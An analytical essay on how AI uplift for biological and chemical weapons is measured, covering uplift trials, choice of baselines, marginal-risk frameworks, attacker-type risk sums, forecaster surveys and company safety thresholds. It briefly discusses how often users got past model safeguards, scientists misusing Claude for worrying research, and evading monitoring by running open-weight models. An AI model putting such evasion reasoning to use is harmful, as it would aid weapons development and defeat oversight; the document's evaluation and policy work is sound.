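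The samples were also small. The novices attempted 60 VCT questions, with two participants per question. Even if all 120 answers had come from people using AI, the margin of error on 27.7% would be about 8 points either way, a range that includes the experts' score. In the illustration with six statements per question, novices without AI would judge about 61% of statements correctly, experts 78%, and novices with AI 81%. By this measure, AI brought novices up to roughly expert level but did not clearly take them beyond it.

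The study relied on participants' own reports to classify them as novices. One person working without AI wrote about drawing on past laboratory experience, so not everyone was a complete beginner.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the novices' 25.3%. A novice who had copied its answers would have easily beaten the experts. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer may well reject it, and the researchers found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

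Deferring to the AI may be a worse strategy in a laboratory than on a test, because following a wrong answer can waste weeks instead of losing a mark. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear improvement in completing the core work.

Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But they used only 18 questions from this test, so 27.8% is about five correct answers. A few participants had also found questions from the test online.

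The researchers also report that 89.6% of people with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use is too strong, because the VCT covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, so there is little reason for a model to refuse many of its questions.

### When both groups have the key paper

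Experts are useful partly because they know what to read. One of the study's tasks, in virology, gave both groups this help by providing the published paper that described the central method. Everyone had two hours to study the paper, then up to eleven hours for six linked exercises, all done on a computer.

This was the only one of the eight sets of tests on which AI did not help. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to interpret literature rather than find it, which left less for a model to add. Scale AI gives the same explanation in its summary of the study.

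Some other evidence fits this explanation. When the researchers ran models alone on the task without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. The supplied paper therefore replaced a kind of help that models are good at providing. One participant without AI also wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved gathering a lot of information.

However, nobody did the task without the paper, so the study can't show that the paper made the difference. Only about 15 people took part. The AI group did better on the fourth exercise, the control group did better on the second, third and fifth, and they tied on the first. That pattern could come from chance or from differences between the participants.

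The task had other flaws. The instructions to participants mistakenly left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the last exercise, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. The omission affected both groups, so it does not easily explain why AI failed to help, but it makes it harder to compare people with models working alone, whose answers the researchers marked on all ten. Two of the four models tested alone also refused most or all of the requests and received zeros for them. Similar refusals may have reduced the help that participants got.

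A better test would give one group the paper, one group AI, one group both and one group neither. If the researchers are right, AI would raise scores more among people without the paper. The test would also separate two baselines that are easy to confuse, having a whole library and having the right paper. Someone with a library must still find the right paper, whereas the study's control group received it from people who already knew the answer.

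### What hiring an expert would involve

An expert's test score does not measure how hard it would be to recruit that expert. The simplest obstacle is money, since the lone attacker in the study by Gupta and colleagues had only $7,500. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would buy 75 hours of advice, about half the time that Active Site's participants could spend in the laboratory, and leave nothing for equipment. One expert also might not be enough, because virologists themselves rely on colleagues with different specialities.

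Secrecy is probably a greater problem. If 30% of experts would alert the authorities, someone who approaches three of them has a 34% chance (0.7³) of not being reported. In the invented example, the chance of success is 40% with an expert's help and 30% with a model's. If a failed approach ends the attempt, seeking an expert is the better choice only when the chance of recruiting one safely is above 75%. Developers can monitor conversations with a chatbot, but someone running an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to tell anyone.

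An expert who agrees to help must also be loyal and competent. Aum Shinrikyo drew its scientists from its own followers, which made betrayal less likely but limited the skills available to the group. Its chief scientist was a virologist, but he may have misunderstood the agent he was using, and the programme failed. An expert therefore raises the chance of success but does not guarantee it.

States can employ whole teams, but that does not solve every problem. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier, and that a programme succeeds only if its members can create knowledge and share it. This is especially difficult in covert programmes, because the measures that prevent detection also keep scientists from sharing what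 they know. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites the book on the importance of expertise.

This history has mixed implications for how much AI would help. If experts achieve less in secret programmes than they could in an ordinary laboratory, the expert baseline is lower than test scores suggest, and a model is a better substitute for them. An attacker can also ask a model about many specialities without having to trust more people. But if programmes failed because their members could not work well together or master practical techniques, better answers would not have helped them much.

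AI Frontiers makes the much larger claim that publicly available models raise the risk by orders of magnitude, because only a few hundred virologists come from top programmes while hundreds of millions of people can use language models. Availability is the best reason to care about substitution, since a model slightly worse than an expert could still matter a great deal to people who could never recruit one. The size of the claimed increase depends on two assumptions, that a novice with a model can do what a virologist can, and that people who want to cause a pandemic are about as common among the new users as among virologists. The VCT addresses only part of the first assumption, and no test of AI could establish the second.

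### Trials with a human adviser

A trial could directly compare a model with a hired expert by giving one group of novices the model and another group a human adviser. No published trial on biological weapons or related laboratory work appears to have done this. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described uplift studies that gave control groups access to human experts, but the large trials described here compare AI with the internet.

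The Los Alamos pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, came closest to using human experts as the baseline, because a specialist briefly helped anyone who got stuck. But both groups could get this help, so the pilot measured what the o1 model added to the internet and a little expert assistance, not whether it was a good replacement for the specialist.

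A trial with four groups could answer both questions. All participants would have internet access, and researchers would randomly assign them to also get a model, an expert adviser, both or neither. Comparing the model-only group with the adviser-only group would show the effect of replacing the adviser with a model. Comparing the group that had both with the adviser-only group would show what a model adds to an expert's help.

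The result would depend on the adviser's role. An adviser who answers typed questions helps in much the same way as a chatbot, while one at the bench can also demonstrate a technique and notice a mistake that the novice would not think to mention. Advisers would vary in ability, so the trial would need several. They would also have to avoid using AI themselves, or the trial would partly compare one model with another. Even then, the trial would measure how much a willing expert helps, but not how likely a novice is to find one.

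### Experts as their own controls

Some people who could do serious harm are already experts. The US Justice Department concluded that a government biodefence scientist was behind the anthrax letters of 2001. For someone like that, the relevant baseline is what they could already do with their own skill and laboratory access, and the model's effect is whatever it adds to that.

OpenAI's 2024 trial compared how biologists performed at the planning stage with and without GPT-4. Anthropic has since run virology uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly with biologists who had doctorates. No published laboratory trial appears to compare experts with and without AI.

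Some critics of novice trials think experts should take priority. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before beginners do. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the risk late.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. Experts would have to be 1,500 times as likely as novices to succeed to pose the same total risk, which is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. This calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm. The larger number of novices does not affect the argument that experts would provide an earlier warning.

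Experts are difficult to study because they differ so much. A researcher with three years' experience and a professor with twenty may both qualify, and in a small trial, one group could easily end up with more of the professors by chance. One proposal is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with AI. Half the experts would use AI first and half second, with the tasks assigned at random.

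This design can separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. Let *u* be the uplift from AI and *g* the improvement from practice. For experts who begin with only the internet, the second score minus the first is *g* + *u* on average. For those who begin with AI, it is *g* − *u*. Subtracting the AI-first group's average change from the internet-first group's leaves 2*u*, so the uplift is half the difference.

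A crossover trial also needs fewer people, because comparing each expert with themselves largely cancels out differences in ability. If the experts' two scores had a correlation of 0.8, for example, 20 experts would give about as precise an estimate as 200 people divided into two groups.

The main weakness is that people remember what a model taught them. If this raises the later internet-only score by *c*, the trial will measure *u* − *c*/2 instead of *u* and so understate the uplift. The ten novices who took the VCT may have had the same problem, since they switched repeatedly between working with and without AI. An expert would not forget a useful technique even after a long gap between tasks, so the tasks would need to require different knowledge but be equally difficult. It would be hard to find such pairs and persuade busy scientists to complete both in a laboratory, where a single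 task can take weeks.

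## What a determined actor could already obtain

Someone with expertise and a laboratory may need little from a language model. Many people extend this point to anyone determined enough, arguing that such a person could read the literature, take a course or pay for help. This argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is often right about individual facts but much less reliable as a prediction of what people would manage to do.

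### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known method for analysing marginal risk. They wrote it for the debate over open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or recall once people have downloaded them. They adapted it from "threat modelling" in computer security, in which analysts list who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. An analyst works through six steps:

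1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as laws and technical checks.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against any new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

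In an uplift trial, the control group's success rate helps estimate existing risk, and the gap between that group and the group with AI is evidence of marginal risk. But the trial provides little evidence about defences, because participants rarely face the police or a supplier who refuses an order.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Their biological example was the 2023 hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues. They found that it addressed the threat and the existing defences at least in part but omitted the other four steps. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but that it can't by itself show that open models make society less safe.

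The paper also cited the RAND and OpenAI planning trials as finding no significant increase in access to information compared with the internet, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Those trials were too small to rule out a useful benefit, so as of early 2024 an added risk had not been shown but remained possible. The paper concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

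The framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, as its creators acknowledge. It also leaves the analyst to choose the baseline. One analyst might compare an open model with the internet, and another with a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail. A claim of "marginal risk" therefore needs a stated baseline just as much as a claim of "uplift" does.

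Kapoor and colleagues judged marginal risk case by case, even where an older technology already existed. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, but the researchers judged that open image models still added considerable risk, because they made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already led to real harm. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

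### "It is already available"

Applied to biological weapons, the argument from availability usually runs like this:

1. The information that the model provides exists elsewhere.
2. This actor could find it, understand it and trust it enough to act on it.
3. The actor would do so if the model were unavailable.
4. Therefore, the model adds nothing.

Checking whether a piece of information exists elsewhere is fairly easy, and it often does. When Mouton and colleagues looked up the most alarming model output from RAND's exercise, they found similar material online. But a project may need many pieces of information, and finding all of them is harder than finding any one. Suppose it needs ten, all public, and someone with a search engine has an independent 90% chance of finding and correctly interpreting each. The chance of getting all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If a model raises the chance for each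 piece to 97%, the chance of getting all ten rises to 74%. A critic who looked up any single piece would probably find it and might conclude that the model was useless.

Whether a person could find and understand the material depends on their expertise. A virologist knows the right search terms and can tell a sound method from a poor one. A beginner may not recognise an important page when they find it, or may not know which of two conflicting pages to believe.

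People also don't do everything they could. Someone capable of learning a subject in six months may give up after two weeks. The phrase "a determined actor" obscures this. If it means a person who will do whatever is necessary, then by definition that person would look for the information elsewhere. The argument then doesn't cover less determined people, whom a model might keep from giving up.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can save time. Suppose a secret project has a 5% chance of discovery each month. It would have a 54% chance of escaping notice if it lasted twelve months (0.95¹²) and an 81% chance if it lasted four (0.95⁴). A model that gave its users only what they would eventually have found could still make them much more likely to finish. It might also help them notice a mistake in their own work, which no published source could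 do.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the baseline should be what an actor could obtain in principle or what the actor would actually obtain. Anthropic has used both in 2026. Its June announcement of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models described uplift as help with causing serious harm that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources". Taken literally, this would exclude a model's explanations of public papers, however many people they helped. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defined uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. That definition is closer to Holland's comparison of two outcomes, and it counts help that a person could have found elsewhere but wouldn't have.

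### Search and laboratory work as barriers

Some researchers think that finding and combining information is a serious obstacle. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and getting a combined answer, and trying to find the pieces oneself, probably without success. The strongest evidence comes from computer-based tests, where novices with models did far better than those with only the internet. If novices could easily find and combine public information themselves, the gap should have been much smaller.

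Models did not help on the virology task for which both groups had the key paper. If that was because having the paper meant they didn't need to search for the information, then search was a barrier that a single well-chosen document could remove.

Other researchers think that laboratory work is the main barrier, and that people with better information will mostly still fail. Their best evidence is the Active Site trial, in which very few participants completed the core tasks, with or without AI models.

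These views are more compatible than they seem. Some of the trial's failures looked like poor technique but turned out to involve the wrong materials, which is a failure of information. Better planning also raises the overall success rate even if most people fail at the lab work. If 5% of people with a good plan can carry it out, and a model raises the share with a good plan from 30% to 60%, overall success doubles, but only from 1.5% to 3%.

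An attacker who makes a weapon must still use it effectively. One of the few chemical examples in the debate is the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, which killed 14 people. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, says that the cult had not worked out where or how to release the sarin, and that the attack could have killed far more people. Götting says that researchers understand this stage less well than laboratory work. Planning studies cover it only on paper, so nobody knows whether a model would help more with this stage than with the others.

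### Adding up the risk from different actors

The same model can help some actors much more than others. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model would give limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.

To estimate the total effect, one can divide potential attackers into types and add up the harm that the model causes through each:

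added harm = Σ *N* × *a* × Δ*p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people or groups of a given type, *a* is the chance that each attempts an attack, Δ*p* is how much the model changes the chance of success, and *h* is the harm from a successful attack. Σ means adding up this product over all types.

The next table gives an invented example with two types of attacker, all of whom make an attempt.

| Attackers (invented figures) | Number | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Added successes |
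|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced groups | 10 | 40% | 44% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 4 |

The model raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points for the groups and 0.4 for the novices, but it adds ten times as many successes among the novices because they outnumber the groups a hundred to one. The fact that 99.5% of novices fail even with AI therefore doesn't show that the added risk is small.

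The result depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If a successful attack by a well-resourced group did more than ten times as much damage as one by a novice, well-resourced groups would account for most of the added harm. That is plausible, since a group with more money and expertise could probably attempt something more ambitious.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 in each. Trials can measure uplift for such rare successes only indirectly, for instance by giving people easier tasks or individual steps and assuming that a model helps about as much with the whole task.

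The formula also holds the number of attempts constant, an assumption that trials can't test. If the model's availability persuaded another 500 novices to make an attempt, they would add 2.5 successes to the 4 in the table. In general, if *a* and *p* are the chances of attempting and succeeding without the model, and *a*′ and *p*′ are the chances with it, the added harm from each type is:

*N* × (*a*′*p*′ − *ap*) × *h*

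Whether AI could increase attempts depends partly on why attacks are so rare now. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill to use a biological weapon doesn't mean wanting to use one. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, and very few of these graduates attack anyone. If hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, giving more people the skill adds little risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears instead that many people have the motive and lack only the ability. The rarity of past attacks fits both views, since the few people with the skill may not have the same motives as everyone else.

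### A sum with estimated numbers

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, tries to do this calculation for individuals and very small groups who might cause an epidemic. Righetti divides people into laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others. For each type, he estimates how many there are, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would try in a given year, and how many would be stopped. He then estimates the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic and the number of deaths.

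| Type of person | Number | Able to make a virus, now | With future AI | Would try each year, now | With future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

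The "future AI" in this scenario also helps people design a convincing plan of attack. Righetti estimates that it would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new abilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower central estimates of 0.1% without the new abilities and 0.6% with them.

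Using the central figures, science and engineering graduates account for roughly 70% of the increase, although each of them remains less likely than a biologist to be able to make a virus or to try. About half of the increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without doctorates. A laboratory trial could test whether 10% more graduates can do the work. But nobody has measured the attempt rates or AI's effect on them, so the calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

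### What forecasters expected

Another approach is to ask many specialists for their overall estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

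This fivefold increase is in predicted risk, not measured uplift. The 0.3% baseline was the experts' forecast with no special assumption about AI, so it should already include the models they knew about and the progress they expected, rather than describe a world without AI. An expert who imagines a model that excels at virology may also imagine other technologies advancing at the same time, and the survey can't separate their effects from the model's.

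The estimates also seem imprecise. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. This was slightly lower than the forecast for AI doing well on a written test, even though helping people make a virus would be far more dangerous. Respondents may have seen both as signs of a generally riskier world and given each a similar number.

The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Experts who learned of the result would not necessarily have put the risk at 1.5%, because they might have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

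Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the Active Site trial. The forecasters also predicted that the risk would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The invented example shows how a fivefold uplift could only double the risk. Novices became five times as likely to succeed, but total successes rose only from 5 to 9.4, because the well-resourced groups accounted for most of the successes without AI.

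### When both groups usually succeed

Suppose that in a realistic trial, 80% of novices completed a dangerous task with the internet alone, and 82% did so with the internet and a model. Uplift would be close to zero, but the most important result would be that four out of five ordinary people could do something dangerous without any help from AI, which is alarming. A report that gave only the uplift would omit that result and make the model seem safe.

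One response is that safeguards on the model would then do little, since blocking every dangerous request would only lower success from 82% to 80%. It would make more sense to strengthen defences that stop people with and without AI, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that legally requiring such checks, combined with stronger safeguards on models, would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Because the survey combined these measures, the fall does not show how much the safeguards on models would achieve alone.

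Another response is that the absolute risk warrants action regardless of the uplift. This is compatible with the first response, since low uplift affects which measures would work but doesn't make the danger acceptable. A small uplift can also matter when there are many attempts. With 1,000 attempts, raising the success rate from 80% to 82% adds 20 successful attacks, though the other 800 would be a more urgent problem.

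Low uplift can also mislead policymakers when two sources of help can replace each other. Suppose 10% of people succeed with neither the dangerous web pages nor the model, and 80% succeed with either one or with both. Removing only one source changes nothing, because people still have the other, but removing both cuts the success rate by 70 percentage points. Someone who studies each source separately will conclude that neither is worth restricting. The same reasoning applies when the alternative source is another AI model.

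No published trial has found a success rate near 80% without AI for a whole dangerous laboratory project. The thought experiment fits a state programme better, because such a programme may already have a good chance of making a known weapon. A model may help such a programme mainly by saving time or by making a more ambitious weapon possible.

### Anthropic on well-resourced actors

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet the company judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models.

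The two judgments use different baselines. To cross the threshold, a model must replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to get by recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was too weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious errors to do this in most areas. But it thought the model could probably speed up a team that already had experts and materially improve its chances of success.

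In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team planned how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the generalists' teams produced better plans than all three specialists' teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. If specialist knowledge made no difference to this task even without the model, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance.

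Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The teams took 16 hours. The saving is large if the estimate is right, but nobody produced the plans without AI to test it.

The company also ran a rare chemical trial, in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, but with three people in that group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result considerably. The internet alone is also a low baseline if the concern is a state programme, whose chemists would have colleagues, private records and years of their own results.

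Anthropic has justified its biological safeguards by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, which access to advanced models could accelerate. The assessment is evidence that the relevant actors exist, but it does not show how much faster they would work with a model.

### Scientists who used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the report contains five biological case studies. None of them involved the Fable or Mythos models.

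In the report, Anthropic also says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, the report adds, "the evidence is no longer certain", as quoted by the radio station WDBO. Anthropic had given Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025, but these were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating a known weapon.

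The cases are evidence that trained scientists chose to use a model for worrying research even though they had other resources. People don't usually keep using a tool that doesn't help them, so this counts against the view that experts have no use for AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times that it provided real-world support for concerns about bad actors covertly using advanced AI (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

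But we can't tell from the scientists' choice how much they gained. They may have used Claude to save an afternoon on a task they could easily have done themselves, or to solve a problem that would otherwise have stopped them. Their intentions are uncertain too. An interviewee in The New York Times says that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised", which is more cautious than Engadget's headline.

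The cases also cannot show whether AI increased the number of attempts. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples it had found, which are not a representative sample, and there is no count of similar scientists who worked without AI. Anthropic could learn more about what the scientists would have done without Claude if it knew what happened after it intervened. Claude probably mattered if their work then slowed or stopped, and probably added little if they continued at the same pace. But Anthropic can only observe what people do with its own models, and a scientist who loses access to Claude may go back to textbooks and colleagues or switch to another company's model.

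## Earlier AI models as part of the baseline

A scientist who loses access to one company's model can often use another company's, so people disagree about whether a baseline should leave AI out. A fixed baseline is what people had on a certain date, or would have without AI, and it stays the same when new models appear. A moving baseline adds each new model or tool once it is available. Most of the trials described so far used a fixed baseline, the internet without AI. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about what people can already do with last year's models.

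### Ten small steps

Suppose that 1% of the people who attempt a difficult task succeed without AI. Developers then release ten models in turn. The first makes success 1.2 times as likely as it was without AI, and each later model makes it 1.2 times as likely as the one before. With the tenth model, the chance of success is:

1% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2%

| Model (invented figures) | Chance of success | Ratio to the previous model | Ratio to no AI |
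|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | – | 1 |
| First | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Sixth | 3.0% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Ninth | 5.2% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Tenth | 6.2% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Measured against a fixed baseline, the sixth model would pass the lower threshold from Anthropic's 2025 trials (2.8) and the ninth would pass the upper one (5). If the developer compared each model only with its predecessor, every release would show the same small gain and none would pass either threshold.

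The steps also get bigger, which the constant ratio doesn't show. The first model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth adds about 1 point, which is as much as the chance of success before AI.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the tenth model's improvement over the ninth, but only about 200 in each to detect its improvement over no AI. A developer that tests each model only against the one before it will usually find no significant difference, even if all ten improvements are real.

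Combining results from separate trials could reveal an overall improvement that no single trial detects. Suppose ten trials with separate participants each estimate a ratio of 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.46. No single result is statistically significant, because each interval includes 1. But the ratios multiply to 6.2, with a 95% interval from about 3.3 to 11.5. The combined evidence is strong because the improvements multiply while chance errors in separate trials partly cancel out. This calculation is possible only if developers use the same task and publish their results.

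Real results depend on the baseline in the same way. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, but about 1.65 times as high as people using the company's previous model. The second figure is 2.53 divided by 1.53, the previous model's own ratio to an internet-only group, and assumes that the two control groups performed equally well.

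### Should other companies' models count?

The main reason to count earlier models in the baseline is that a company controls only its own releases, and a moving baseline measures what those releases change. If a freely available model already gives an attacker a 6% chance of success, withholding a new one that would raise the chance to 6.2% does very little good, because the attacker will use the old model. Everyone else will lose whatever benefits the new one would have brought.

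This defence works best when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it or stop people from removing its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still monitor users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Assuming attackers can use a closed model freely may therefore set the baseline too high.

But every developer can make the same argument at the same time. If two companies have equally helpful models, withholding only one changes little, but withholding both could prevent the whole increase. If five companies had each made two releases in the earlier example, each company's steps would multiply to only 1.44, and none would be accountable for the total of 6.2.

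A moving baseline also favours the company that releases second. The first company to release a much better model is responsible for the whole increase over the old baseline, while a competitor that releases an equal model a week later adds almost nothing. This gives cautious companies a reason to wait, but it also lets the least cautious one decide when the baseline moves.

With a fixed baseline, once one model exceeds a threshold, every later model of similar ability does too, including a small company's model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Requiring expensive safeguards for that model might achieve little. A fixed baseline also becomes less realistic each year, because fewer people do without AI.

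### Thresholds tied to 2021 and 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic both use baselines tied to specific dates in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to 2021 in two places. The first is in the five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework, that a danger must meet for OpenAI to track it. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people can't currently cause it without frontier AI (the most advanced models), using existing tools and resources (“e.g., available as of 2021”).

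The exclusion of frontier AI is important because, if "currently" and "existing tools" included other companies' models, a danger would stop being net new as soon as any model made it possible, and OpenAI could then stop tracking it.

A harm can be net new because of its scale, its cost or who causes it, even if it is a familiar kind of harm. States had made biological weapons long before 2021, but a beginner making one could still count. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only threats that pass all five tests at once. This could matter because a harm might fail the net-new test if the same kind of attacker could already cause it in 2021 at much the same cost, even if AI encouraged more of these attackers to try.

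The second reference to 2021 is in the threshold for "High" capability, which triggers safeguards before release. A model reaches this threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is close to having no AI, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, although some people had access to GPT-3 in 2021. "Unlimited access" makes the baseline more generous than most real situations, since an attacker might have the tools but little time to use them.

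OpenAI chooses its baseline date according to the risk. For AI that speeds up AI research, it uses its own researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline. It gives no date for its higher "Critical" level in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. It does not state a baseline for known weapons. The threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist, and a footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this second threshold.

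| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices making known weapons | Unlimited access to tools from 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts developing novel threats | None |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

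The main difference between the two dates is that GPT-4 came out between them, in March 2023. A model exactly as helpful as GPT-4 would provide some uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline but none over Anthropic's 2023 baseline. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised biologists' accuracy by less than one point out of ten, which suggests that the gap is modest, at least for planning. Models have improved so much since then that choosing between 2021 and 2023 probably matters much less than choosing between either year and the present.

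Companies can also change these definitions, since the policies that contain them are voluntary. According to Anthropic, the May 2026 version of its policy revised the threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat the company was worried about. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The immediate worry was cybersecurity, so the biological baseline may stay the same.

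### Two baselines in one legal document

The law now makes some of these choices more important. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so the 2023 baseline in its main policy is voluntary.

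OpenAI's legal document sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Tier 1 model gives "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or a minor benefit to experts. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold, including its 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold.

The Tier 1 baseline therefore has no date. Search engines now include AI summaries, and publicly available tools include capable open-weight models. A new model might offer little beyond today's search engines but be far more helpful than anything available in 2021, and so fit the descriptions of both Tier 1 and Tier 2. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher tier, but someone who read only the Tier 1 description could conclude that the model was harmless.

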